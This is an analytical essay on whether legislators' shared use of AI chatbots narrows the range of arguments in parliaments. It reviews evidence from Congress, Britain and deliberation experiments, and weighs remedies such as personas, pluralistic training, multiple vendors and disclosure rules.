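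The criticism is convincing, but the trivial part is still relevant to monoculture. Suppose a bill has three flaws. The best adviser finds two, and a weaker adviser finds only the third. Together they find all three, but two copies of the best adviser would miss the third. A hundred offices that ask one chatbot about the bill are in much the same position as the two copies, although its answers vary randomly, so a few offices may find something new. The example wouldn't justify replacing the best adviser with the weaker one, and two advisers who both found only the third flaw would do worse than the best one alone.

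### Where the comparison with hiring fails

In the hiring models, every candidate has one true value and all companies want the most valuable people, but members of opposing parties often disagree about what would make a bill good. The jury theorem similarly needs a correct answer that doesn't depend on how the group decides. The number of homes a bill will add is such an answer, even if nobody knows it yet. The question of whether those homes are worth the loss of a meadow may not have a correct answer, and philosophers disagree about whether questions of value do. Coverage matters either way, because members can benefit from hearing a reason even if they never agree on how much weight to give it.

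Speakers mostly want to persuade, and a persuasive argument may be worth repeating. They also gain less than companies do from finding something new. A company that finds a good candidate its rivals overlooked keeps the benefit. If a member revives the rainwater argument and the bill improves, most of the benefit goes to people whose homes are spared flooding, and the member may get only a brief mention in the local paper. The guarantee that choice limits the loss to a factor of two depends on companies gaining the full value of a better source, so it doesn't apply to members who gain little from adding a neglected argument.

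Members of a party also coordinate on purpose. *Voting in Search of the Public Good* applies the jury theorem to legislators on the condition that each person votes on their own best judgement and not with a block or faction. In most parliaments members usually vote with their party, so the chamber has few independent voices to lose. Suppose two parties have 50 members each, with a correlation of 0.5 between the errors of members of the same party and none between the parties. The 100 members then count as about 3.9 independent voices. If both parties start using the same model, and this raises the correlation between them to 0.2, the number falls to 2.8. That drop is small in absolute terms, but it weakens an important check, since a party's opponents are the people most likely to point out its mistakes.

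A shared source can also be accurate enough to justify the loss of diversity. If a chamber's votes are so correlated that it behaves like nine independent members who are each right 60 per cent of the time, its majority is right 73 per cent of the time. A chamber that followed a source that was right 95 per cent of the time would do much better. This is why legislatures already have shared research services and budget offices. But however accurately a source assesses the proposed options, the chamber can still miss a better one that nobody has proposed.

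## Have legislatures' speeches and bills become more alike?

Nobody has shown that AI has made any legislature's speeches or bills more alike. The closest evidence comes from the US Congress, where AI-written texts share a political lean. But most of these texts are remarks inserted into the record, such as tributes, that no member delivered in debate. A fair test would have to account for how much legislators copied before they had chatbots.

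### Copied bills and party lines

State legislators in the US have long introduced "model bills", which interest groups write for them. In 2019 USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a two-year investigation of the practice. The newspapers used software to compare known model bills with nearly a million bills from Congress and all 50 states, and found at least 10,000 near-complete copies from the previous eight years. More than 4,000 of the copies benefited industry, and more than 2,100 of the 10,000 became law.

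Copies made up only about 1 per cent of bills, but the software compared only wording, so it missed bills that borrowed an idea in new words. A single text can also spread widely even when copying is rare overall. "Right to Try" bills, which give terminally ill patients access to drugs that regulators have not fully approved, passed in 41 states and then in Congress. A consultant to a chain of cancer hospitals came up with the name, and focus groups liked it best. Nobody has traced a comparable spread of one policy to a chatbot.

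It isn't new either for legislators not to know where their texts come from. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, was stunned to learn that he had put his name to 72 copied bills. Members there recruit co-sponsors with short memos that leave out a bill's wording and its author. The journalists interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills, and 20 either did not know the source or claimed to have written at least part of the text.

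Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, who studies lobby groups at Columbia University, found that inexperienced legislators copy more from them. These legislators know that they are pro-business, for example, but not how to turn that into a bill. If they now ask a chatbot instead of a lobby group, their bills would not necessarily become less varied, but the source would be harder to trace. Journalists could match each copied bill to an original, whereas a chatbot may word the same proposal differently for every office.

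Speeches had shared sources too, such as the talking points of Canadian party leaders. In Britain the whips, who enforce party discipline, give MPs questions to ask. When Tugendhat mocked colleagues for their chatbot phrases, he also complained about the whips' questions and about "ChatGPT turning a handout into a speech". In that last case the arguments already come from the party's handout, and the chatbot may even make the speeches less alike than if every MP had read it aloud.

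### AI text in the Congressional Record

The largest study of AI text in a legislature is a blog post, *Who Uses AI in Congress?* (Decker, 2026). Decker ran the detector Pangram on every bill and on the whole Congressional Record, the official account of proceedings, from January 2023 onwards. In the latest three months, Pangram flagged 25 per cent of the documents that members submitted to the Record.

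Very little of this text comes from debate. Members can insert undelivered remarks into the Record, such as congratulations to a constituent or an editorial they liked. About 26 per cent of these were largely AI-written, compared with about 3 per cent of floor speeches. Including speeches written partly with AI nearly doubles the floor speech figure, but it is still far below the estimates of around 20 per cent for Canada and Australia. Those estimates excluded short remarks, which may explain some of the difference.

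The AI texts were wordier than the human ones and used "we" more often than "I". They also referred less often to particular bills or other specifics, which fits the laboratory finding that models give more general reasons than people do. A sentence about the importance of strong communities is harder for a listener to check than a claim about a named bill.

Decker had Claude rate how liberal or conservative each text was on five dimensions, including economic policy, social policy and the scope of the federal government. The ratings correlated well with DW-NOMINATE, a standard measure of legislators' ideology based on their votes. Within both parties, AI texts were more socially progressive than human ones, even after Decker controlled for each member's own ideology. The difference equalled about 30 per cent of the gap between the parties.

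That difference is large for a single text but small for Congress as a whole. If AI wrote 3 per cent of floor speeches and moved each by 30 per cent of the party gap, the average speech would move by 0.9 per cent of the gap. The average inserted remark would move by nearly 8 per cent of the gap. Neither shift would necessarily make the parties more alike.

Decker doubts that AI caused the difference, even in these figures. Offices choose which texts to give to AI, and may well choose a tribute to a community clinic over a speech on border security. The tribute will probably sound more progressive whoever writes it. Allowing for a member's ideology doesn't solve this problem, because the same member can produce both texts. Decker also suspects that the ratings pick up the style of AI companies' models. Claude may have rated a text as progressive because of a few words that these models often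 use, even if the text took no position on any policy.

Bills showed a smaller lean, which seemed to come from resolutions and not from substantive legislation. Members who used AI did not introduce more bills once Decker accounted for how productive they already were. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI influences decisions. It is reassuring about ideology but less informative about whether policy options are being lost. Decker did not compare the bills' provisions with one another, and if every housing bill lacked a tax on empty land, the bills' average ideology might not change.

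Decker calls the post a first pass at a paper and has withdrawn one result. The post originally reported that staff who moved between offices took their AI habits with them. Decker later found that the analysis had not controlled for the general rise in AI use over time, and the corrected analysis showed no such effect. The post's introduction still contains the withdrawn claim.

The results also depend on one detector, Pangram, and the company's Max Spero supplied much of the detection for free. The data begin in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so they include no earlier period for comparison. This is probably a bigger problem than false alarms, since Pangram flagged almost nothing in older texts from Wales and from American newspapers. A commenter from the POPVOX Foundation added that the House's version of Copilot sometimes blocks political text, which could itself steer AI use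 towards ceremonial remarks.

### Marker words

Counts of words that chatbots use unusually often are weaker evidence than Decker's, but the ten-year count for Congress mentioned earlier suggests the same conclusion. These words became more common mainly in the House. On the 20 days when they were most concentrated, they appeared mostly in tributes and in speeches for uncontroversial bills. Members of both parties praised very different people for their "unwavering" commitment.

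In 2025 the marker words became less common, though they stayed above their old level. It is more likely that newer models tended to use different words than that politicians used AI less that year. If the models' wording did change, counts based on a fixed list of words can fall while AI use is still rising.

The British evidence is the increased use of a single phrase. Windows Central's *British politicians are apparently using ChatGPT to write their speeches* (2025) reports that MPs had said "I rise to speak" 635 times by September 2025, compared with 231 times in the whole of 2024. MPs first used the phrase almost 200 years ago. The July 2024 general election interrupted sittings and brought in more than 300 new members, who may have copied the phrase from one another. Still, the increase is so steep that chatbots probably contributed.

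### The missing comparison

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared the range of arguments in a legislature before and after its members began using AI. The closest study is about petitions.

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studies a platform that gave its AI writing tool to users in some countries but not others. Before the tool arrived, the average similarity between petitions from the same week and country was 0.240, on a scale from −1 to 1. Access to the tool raised it by 0.056, or 23 per cent. The comparison between countries makes it unlikely that a worldwide change in petition topics caused the rise. But similarity scores of this kind mix topic, style and argument, and unlike most legislators, people who start petitions have no party line to follow.

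Before-and-after comparisons can easily mislead. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) reports that comments in Reddit's political forums only appeared to grow more alike after ChatGPT's release; the effect disappeared with a correction for comment length. People who had posted both before and after the release did not become more typical of their forums, and in three of the four groups they became slightly less so. Newcomers wrote a little more alike than established users, and in some groups they wrote 73 per cent of the later comments.

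A study of a legislature would have to account for differences in text length and changes in membership. Decker found that AI texts are longer, which alone could raise a crude similarity score, and every election replaces some of the speakers. Researchers would do better to compare recurring debates, such as those on the annual budget. They could take the same number of speeches, all of equal length, from each year and follow the members who served throughout.

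Even a careful study might find no increase in similarity between speeches in Congress at present, because a shared model makes two speeches more alike only if it contributed to both. With an adoption share of 3 per cent, it would have contributed to both speeches in fewer than one pair in a thousand (0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009). At Australia's 22 per cent, it would have done so in about one pair in twenty. An unchanged average in Congress would therefore be weak evidence that AI drafts are varied, and the Australian parliament would be a better place to test for the effect.

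### Summaries of debates

AI summaries can also leave out arguments that speakers made in a debate. Few members sit through a whole debate, and those who read a summary instead will miss whatever it omits. If many offices use the same summariser, they may all miss the same speakers' arguments.

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, tested this at University College Dublin with 50 European Parliament debates from 2005–06 (1,242 speeches). They chose old debates because the Parliament later stopped translating its transcripts. Five models each summarised every debate in four ways, from both the original multilingual transcript and the official English translation, producing 2,000 summaries.

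Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers scored how well the reconstruction matched the real speech. This catches errors that ordinary scores miss. In an invented debate about buying doughnuts for the office, an ordinary score gave 0.72 to a summary that swapped two speakers' positions and only 0.62 to an accurate paraphrase. Scoring each speaker separately gave the swapped summary 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.56. Three experts checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96 per cent of them accurate.

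Most of the models' summaries underrepresented people who spoke in the middle of a debate. Two small models, Google's Gemma 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, left many of them out entirely, while OpenAI's GPT-5 showed little of this bias. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention made no significant difference. It did help to have the model first summarise each speech under headings such as position, argument and proposal, then combine the material under each heading, and then write the final summary.

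The equation that Cunningham and colleagues fitted for Claude Sonnet 4 implies the following accuracy scores, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Speaker's place in the debate | Summary in one step | Summary in several steps |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Middle | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Last | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The stepwise method evened out the scores partly by lowering the first speaker's. Some of that speaker's advantage may be deserved, since debates in the European Parliament usually open with the people responsible for the proposal and the party groups' lead speakers. But backbenchers, who tend to speak later, are probably the most likely to raise a problem like the rainwater.

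Two other biases remained under the stepwise method. The Claude models represented non-English speeches less accurately, even when they worked from the official translation. They also included more of what left-of-centre parties had said, as did Phi-4 once the stepwise method had reduced its neglect of middle speakers. The summaries treated parties differently mainly in how much they left out, not in how often they misstated the parties' views. Cunningham and colleagues did not establish the cause, and the left's speeches may have been easier to summarise.

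Minority opinions can also drop out when a model condenses comments from the public. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 18 models summarise them. The summaries consistently under-represented minority positions. The size of the effect is less certain, because most of the scoring was done by a program trained on people's ratings. Its scores correlated with those ratings at only about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose chatbot.

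### The Habermas Machine

Some systems go beyond summarising and draft a statement for a whole group to endorse. The best-known is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five.

Each member privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The machine then held a simulated election among the drafts and showed the group the winner. Members wrote criticisms, and the machine used them to revise the statement. In a separate test without the criticism stage, people preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators had some training and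 a cash incentive, but they weren't professionals.

To find out whether minority views survived, Tessler and colleagues placed every opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement. They then estimated the weight w in

statement's position = w × minority's position + (1 − w) × majority's position

Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share of the group, and rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. On a scale where the majority's position is +1 and the minority's is −1, this change would move the statement from +0.42 to +0.28.

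The statements therefore kept the minority's position, but this measure can't show whether they kept its reasons, because a statement can move towards a minority by adding "however, some people have concerns" without naming any. Outside raters found no significant difference between the machine's statements and the human mediators' statements in whether they included the minority view.

Members' own views also converged. The share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent in the first set of experiments. The majority gained supporters in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. Views did not converge in groups whose members only read one another's opinions, so the group statements probably caused the convergence.

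A single AI mediator serving many groups could also push all of them the same way. Tessler and colleagues looked for this in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. Every group discussed the same nine questions, and on five there was some evidence that views moved in the same direction across groups. Support for easier asylum rules, for instance, rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Groups whose statements leaned further towards a proposal did not shift significantly more towards it, so the researchers conclude that the model's bias did not cause the movement. But because that test compares groups with one another, it could miss a bias that affected all of them equally.

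Philosophical critics object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never made consensus the purpose of debate. Tessler and colleagues had already argued that a group statement can record disagreement, and that members may endorse it as a fair account without agreeing with all of it. That answer works better for a citizens' assembly than for a parliament. A parliament can decide by majority vote, so its minority doesn't need to sign a joint statement and may do more good by stating its objection as strongly as it can.

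In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) stress that the simulated election did most to win people's endorsement. Its designers can also change the voting rule to give minorities more weight. An ordinary chatbot runs no such election, so a committee clerk who asks one for a compromise text can't count on the same results. The citizens' assembly replicated the main findings, but the same team ran it.

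### The tariff formula

The best-known suspicion that a chatbot supplied a government's policy concerns the US president, not a legislature. On 2 April 2025 Donald Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the country's trading partners. Each rate came from a short formula, with a minimum of 10 per cent:

rate = ½ × (US imports from the country − US exports to it) / US imports from the country

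If the US bought $100 billion of goods from a country and sold it $40 billion, the rate was 30 per cent. The government's published formula looked more sophisticated because it also divided by two parameters, ε and φ. Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) explains that officials had set these at 4 and 0.25, which multiply to 1 and so don't affect the rate.

Users of X soon found that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok would all suggest a version of this formula when asked for an "easy" way to fix trade deficits and put the US on "an even playing field". Fortune (2025) quotes The Verge as saying the chatbots did this "with remarkable consistency", and Dawn adds that The Verge ran its own test with similar wording. This is an informal example of rival models converging on one policy option.

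The wording of the request explains part of it. Futurism's *Trump Tariffs Show Signs of Being Written by AI* describes a prompt that also asked for a 10 per cent minimum, a figure from the president's announcement. The people who wrote such prompts already knew what answer they were looking for. Grok's answer also included a warning that the method was flawed. The chatbots were asked how to calculate tariffs, and answering that is different from recommending them.

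The formula also has a plausible human source, so the match doesn't prove that anyone in the White House used a chatbot. Star Tribune's *Inside President Trump’s whirlwind decision to blow up global trade* notes that the formula resembles a method that trade adviser Peter Navarro published during Trump's first term. Navarro urged the president to adopt a formula based on trade deficits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Weighed Even Bigger Tariffs in Push by China Hawk Navarro* (2025). A later book by two White House reporters describes Trump working through the sums with Navarro, according to Herald Business' *New York Times White House reporters publish 'Regime Change'*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead credited the Council of Economic Advisers.

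The match is stronger evidence that officials used a chatbot if they were unlikely to choose the formula without one. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that officials used a chatbot, and a 90 per cent chance that they would end up with this formula if they did. If officials working without a chatbot had only a 10 per cent chance of choosing it, the match should raise the reader's estimate of chatbot use to 69 per cent. If Navarro's influence made that chance 60 per cent, the estimate should rise only to 27 per cent.

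The chatbots and the officials may also have drawn on the same material. Gizmodo points out that chatbots imitate what people often post online, so a chatbot asked for an easy method would naturally suggest a crude one that had circulated for years.

The case also doesn't show that a shared model kept decision-makers from seeing better options. According to the Star Tribune, aides from several agencies had spent weeks preparing options that reflected a wide range of trading practices. Trump had these options when he chose the simple formula.

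## Ways to keep the range of arguments wide

Offices, vendors and parliaments can all help keep the range of arguments wide. Researchers have tested some ways to do this, mostly on stories, slogans and short essays and rarely on political speech.

### Changing the request

The easiest remedy is to ask the model for several different positions before choosing one. Verbalized Sampling, reworded requests and deliberately varied essays all made models' answers more varied, but even five models together missed many of the arguments that only one person had made. The remedy also depends on an aide suspecting that the first draft is ordinary. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) describes a tool that shows users which answers are common. Ten of the study's 16 participants said it had changed how they think about AI-written content. The sample is small, though, and a writer who knows that an opening is common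 may still use it.

An aide can also give the model the office's own material first, such as notes from a meeting with constituents, so that each office makes a different request. If a member who once ran a hostel supplies notes on evictions, the draft will probably cover evictions even if the model would not raise them by default. The model also supplies a smaller share of the points, so two speeches are less likely to repeat each other.

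There is little direct evidence for this remedy. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that research on homogenisation has rarely varied the stage at which a person contributes. In the British experiment on AI-assisted paragraphs, giving the model a finished paragraph roughly halved the distortion, while giving it bullet points hardly helped. Full sentences are therefore probably safer than a few key words, although the experiment measured how writers came across, not how varied their arguments were.

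Some offices give the model the member's past statements to work from. This should make members sound less like one another, but it also steers the model towards arguments the member has already made rather than new ones. And if a chatbot wrote last year's speeches, the model will copy the chatbot's habits as if they were the member's.

Telling the model the member's position too early can also narrow its answers. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models covered fewer of the views people had expressed when the prompt revealed the user's own belief. The paper attributes this to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An aide would do better to ask first for arguments on all sides, then supply the member's position and notes when asking for the speech.

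### Personas

A persona is a description of an imaginary speaker, such as a retired nurse in a farming town, whom the model has to imitate. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, tested personas on three commercial models that wrote short stories, smartphone slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects. They compared the results with people's answers to the same tasks, using the ratio

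ρ = (1 − average similarity of the model's texts) / (1 − average similarity of people's texts)

A ratio of 1 means the model's texts are as varied as people's. With ordinary prompts, the ratio was below 1 for all nine combinations of model and task. Azad and Baten then prompted the models with 32 personalities, one for each combination of high and low on five traits. The ratio rose in eight of the nine cases, though mostly not to the human level. For GPT-5.4's slogans, it rose from 0.18 to 0.93.

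Choosing the personas as a set can further increase the variety of answers. Moon (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, used a search program to develop personas whose answers would differ from one another. On the task of listing uses for everyday objects, answers were 78.8 per cent more diverse than without personas, and 98.5 per cent of them were still valid uses.

Varied personas don't guarantee answers that resemble those of a real population. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies. On a personality questionnaire, most models' answers formed clusters, while people's were spread more evenly. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 hardly helped, and extra training on role-play narrowed the range further in both cases tested. On 131 moral scenarios, a persona's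 political ideology explained at most 0.5 per cent of the variation in any model's answers. One model gave the same answer for every persona on 17 of the scenarios.

Most of these were small open models, and the researchers had no human answers to the moral scenarios for comparison. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that telling a model to write as a trade union hardly helped it raise the points real unions had raised. A persona may change a model's tone or position, but "a farmer near a river" contains no information about where the water goes. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) describes personas built from people's real survey answers, because demographic traits are only a proxy for the variety in what people say. These personas supply real opinions, though not necessarily local facts.

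Personas also need coordination, because they widen a chamber's range of arguments only if different offices use different ones. A parliament's computing department could put a different persona in each office's system prompt, but few members would accept the department slanting their drafts. Each member's own background is a better starting point, because members' backgrounds already differ.

Many members will have little reason to make the effort. Azad and Baten estimate what sameness costs a user as

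cost = value of being distinctive × (1 − e^(−XΔ))

where X is the number of other people using the same model and Δ is how much more alike its texts are than people's. For GPT-5.4's slogans, Δ was 0.331, so with ten other users the cost is 96 per cent of the value of being distinctive. Personas reduced Δ to about 0.03 and so would reduce the cost to about a quarter of that value. The formula treats a difference in similarity scores as the chance that two texts clash, so these percentages are only illustrative. But it makes the incentive clear. For a member who is putting the party's position on the record, being distinctive is worth almost nothing, so the cost of sameness is close to zero too.

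### A pair of assistants

An office can also consult two models and give each a different job. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* with 247 people, who each wrote one argumentative and one creative essay, spending about five minutes on each. Some had no AI, some had either Claude or ChatGPT, and some had both. When people had both, one assistant focused on counterarguments and persuasiveness in the argumentative essays and the other on logic and evidence. The assistants gave comments of at most 50 words each.

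A program extracted the key points of each essay and measured how similar they were across writers.

| | No AI | One assistant | Specialised pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of ideas | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.737 |
| Gain in quality over no AI, on a scale from 1 to 5 | – | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Ideas were significantly more alike with one assistant than with no AI. With the pair of assistants, they were about as alike as with no AI. The paper concludes that the pair preserved more diversity than the single assistant, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.065). The effects are also small, and the averages cover both arguments and story elements.

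Even if the benefit is real, its cause is unclear. The pair differed from the single assistant by using two models, two vendors and two assigned roles. If the roles produced the benefit, an office could get the same result by asking one chatbot for counterarguments and then, separately, for evidence. The researchers also excluded 41 per cent of their recruits, and suspect that many of these were automated programs. If some AI-written essays remained in the group without AI, they may have made that group look less varied than it should.

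The experiment is more relevant to an office that asks an assistant for comments than to one that asks for a whole speech. Participants with two assistants felt overwhelmed or confused more often than those with one, and found the support less helpful. An aide with an hour to finish a speech may well turn off the second assistant.

### Training models to cover more views

Vendors can reduce the need for such tricks by changing what they reward in training. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* distinguishes several goals. Overton pluralism means an answer covers the range of views people hold on an issue. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as acceptable at a given time. Distributional pluralism means the model gives each answer about as often as people do. Steerable pluralism means it faithfully follows a viewpoint the user specifies.

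These goals would affect a legislature differently. If 2 per cent of people would raise the rainwater problem, a model with distributional pluralism would raise it in about 2 per cent of drafts. A hundred offices that each took one draft would then be as likely to find it as if each had written its own. A model with Overton pluralism might instead give every office the same balanced list of eight views. Each office would see more arguments than before, but if the rainwater problem came ninth, no office would see it. Overton pluralism therefore suits a briefing on the bill, and distributional pluralism suits a finished speech.

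Researchers have studied Overton pluralism less than the other two goals, but it has its own benchmark. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues surveyed 1,208 people, chosen to represent the US population, on 60 questions. They identified the viewpoints on each question from participants' agree and disagree votes. A viewpoint counted as covered if the people who held it felt the model's answer represented them. The eight models tested scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning they covered roughly two in five viewpoints. They generally covered popular viewpoints better than rare ones.

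Political neutrality may conflict with this kind of coverage. OpenAI's o4-mini covered by far the most viewpoints on the political questions, but American readers in an earlier study rated it the second most slanted model. Across the benchmark's political answers, less slant went with less coverage (a correlation of −0.41). One possible reason is that cautious answers avoid offending people without making anyone feel represented. A vendor that trains its model only for neutrality could therefore narrow the range of arguments in its drafts.

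Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models for coverage directly. In simplified form, their reward for each answer was

reward = 1.5 × share of listed views covered + 0.3 × share of the answer's views that are distinct

plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Suppose the list has six views, and an answer offers five, of which three match the list and one is a duplicate. It earns 1.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.99. Replacing the duplicate with another view from the list would raise the reward to 1.30. Without the second term, the model learned to inflate its coverage by writing longer and longer answers.

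A trained model with 8 billion parameters scored 47.2 on the researchers' own test, while the much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when asked for many views. Training also raised the small model's score from 0.337 to 0.428 on an adjusted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, slightly below GPT-5.4's 0.441. The benchmark result is the better guide, because the small model had trained on the same kind of data as the first test.

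An OpenAI model wrote the original list of views for that training data, and people only reviewed it. If several vendors trained on such a list, their models would cover more views but all leave out the same ones. Researchers have also done little to check whose views a model covers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* found only four eligible studies of Overton pluralism, and none of them compared countries or social groups. A parliament in Cardiff or Stockholm therefore has little evidence on whether a model that covers American views would also cover the views of its own voters.

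### Several vendors, public models and notice of changes

Buying from several vendors limits the damage that one of them can do. Suppose AI drafts 20 per cent of a chamber's speeches, and an update moves one vendor's drafts 10 points in favour of rent control. The chamber's average moves by 2 points if that vendor supplies all the drafts, but by only half a point if it supplies a quarter of them. A sudden gap between one vendor's drafts and everyone else's is also easier to notice than a change in all of them.

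Using several vendors helps much less with faults that all their models share. If every model leans the same way, the chamber shifts just as far however it divides its contracts. Arguments that every model omits also stay missing. If Poole-Dayan and colleagues' eight models had each covered 38 per cent of viewpoints independently of the others, together they would have covered 1 − 0.62⁸, or about 98 per cent. They actually covered 69 per cent, which is what two or three independent models would achieve. Shared omissions may not explain the whole shortfall, since some people may rarely feel that any answer represents them. Even so, a parliament that paid for eight models would clearly not get eight independent sources of argument.

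Jain and colleagues argue that a severe bottleneck in access to jobs or education is a problem even when its criteria are legitimate, because any flaw in a single test affects everyone who must pass it. By the same reasoning, a parliament that has an excellent model should still find a second one, without waiting for proof that the first is biased. It should also check which model each product runs on, because Copilot and ChatGPT can both run on OpenAI's models.

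A publicly funded model could provide drafts from a developer with different interests. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released one called Apertus in 2025, along with its training data. A parliament can run an open model on its own computers and keep the same version indefinitely, so no vendor can change its defaults overnight. Outsiders can also search the training data for the origin of a habit, as researchers did for the lighthouse keeper called Elias. But a public model trained on the same web pages as commercial models, or on their answers, may well produce the same common arguments. It would also create a monoculture if every member used it, and a government that controlled its funding might be tempted to influence it.

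Parliaments could also require vendors to publish their system prompts, as xAI does for Grok. Anyone could then spot an instruction to avoid "woke" answers, but not a preference the model acquired in training. To catch both, vendors would have to announce changes to the prompt or the model and keep the old version available for a few weeks. A central team in the parliament could then send the same requests to both versions and generate the thousands of drafts needed to detect a small shift.

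### Disclosure and office rules

The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the global organisation of national parliaments, advises its members to "label AI-assisted documents, specifying the tool and version used", but the advice isn't binding. Suvanto and colleagues searched their recent British and Swedish texts for chatbot names and related terms, and found no disclosures of chatbot use. The search could have missed a few, because its general terms were in English and the researchers had removed headers and signatures from the Swedish motions. The result is still strong evidence that voluntary labelling has failed in both parliaments.

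Members have a reason not to disclose that they use AI to write speeches. Suvanto and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of British respondents did not support parliamentarians using AI assistants. A member who labels a speech as AI-drafted takes the blame, while colleagues who use the same chatbot without disclosing it do not, so disclosure probably has to be compulsory to work.

Labels on political speech that record which AI tool and version helped draft it would be useful mainly as evidence of each vendor's share of the drafting, which nobody has measured. They wouldn't add missing arguments to a debate. The labels should also state what the AI did, because "AI-assisted" could describe a speech whose spelling a chatbot corrected or one for which it supplied every argument.

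Rules about use go further than labels, but they are hard to enforce. US House staff may use AI to help draft legislation but not to finalise it. Penalties include suspension and dismissal. For a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, nobody the Post asked could name a case of enforcement, and most staffers said they didn't know the rules. A single office's rules may work only a little better. A Republican press secretary recently found a press assistant breaking their office's policy.

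Senator Slotkin's ban on AI-written "final products", backed by unannounced checks, is among the strictest policies reporters have described. Staff must also take AI training. Slotkin said she wanted to allow new tools without "absolute schlock showing up in my memos". The policy should keep chatbot prose out of the senator's speeches, but it does less to protect the range of arguments, because an aide can still get reasons from a chatbot and put them in their own words.

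### Looking for missing arguments

A parliament can also seek arguments that are missing from its members' drafts, without regulating the drafts. Committees in many parliaments already publish open calls for evidence. These calls can reach people with information the models lack, like the commenter on American airspace whose figure of 36 days ended up in the final rule.

Whom a committee asks matters more than how many people it asks. A hundred offices writing separately had an 87 per cent chance of raising the rainwater problem, but if ten residents of streets that flood each have a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one does is 97 per cent (1 − 0.7¹⁰). An open call mostly attracts people who already follow the committee's work, so clerks may need to directly invite people who don't.

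AI can weaken this remedy too. Citizens and lobbyists may draft their submissions with the same chatbots as the members, and a committee that receives thousands of submissions will be tempted to have a model sort them. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) reports that leading models overestimated the number of distinct viewpoints in a discussion and misread passages that concede a point. A clerk who relied on such a count could think the evidence was more varied than it was. It would be safer for a person to read a random sample of the submissions, along with any that the model could not match to a common argument.

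### What the remedies cost

Pushing a model to produce distinct views can move it away from views that people hold. Fu and colleagues varied how much their reward favoured distinct views over coverage. These are the results for questions with five listed views.

| Weight on coverage : weight on distinctness | Coverage score | Share of distinct views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 53.9 | 91.4% |
| 5 : 1 | 54.6 | 97.7% |
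| 3 : 1 | 48.8 | 98.5% |
| 1 : 1 | 43.7 | 99.0% |

A little pressure towards distinct views did no harm, but more of it reduced coverage by a fifth and added almost no variety. A speechwriter who keeps asking for "something nobody else will say" may likewise get arguments that other people wouldn't defend. Someone who knows the subject has to take the time to sort the neglected arguments from the merely odd ones.

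Restrictions on AI drafting also put the offices that obey them at a disadvantage. The Republican press secretary complained that the office "could churn out so many op-eds" if it used AI more freely. A rule for the whole chamber would be fairer between offices with similar staff, but it would burden poorly staffed members most. A US senator's office can assign a speech to someone else, while Amber Hulse in South Dakota has no full-time staff and would have to write it alone or not give it.

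Banning chatbots might not make an inexperienced legislator's arguments more varied. Inexperienced state legislators already copy more of their bills from lobby groups than experienced ones do, and a member who lost access to a chatbot might rely on a lobbyist's handout instead. Shared human researchers would be a better substitute, but small legislatures often can't afford them. Asking members to write down their own reasons before they open the chatbot would take only a few minutes per speech, though nobody could check that they had done it.
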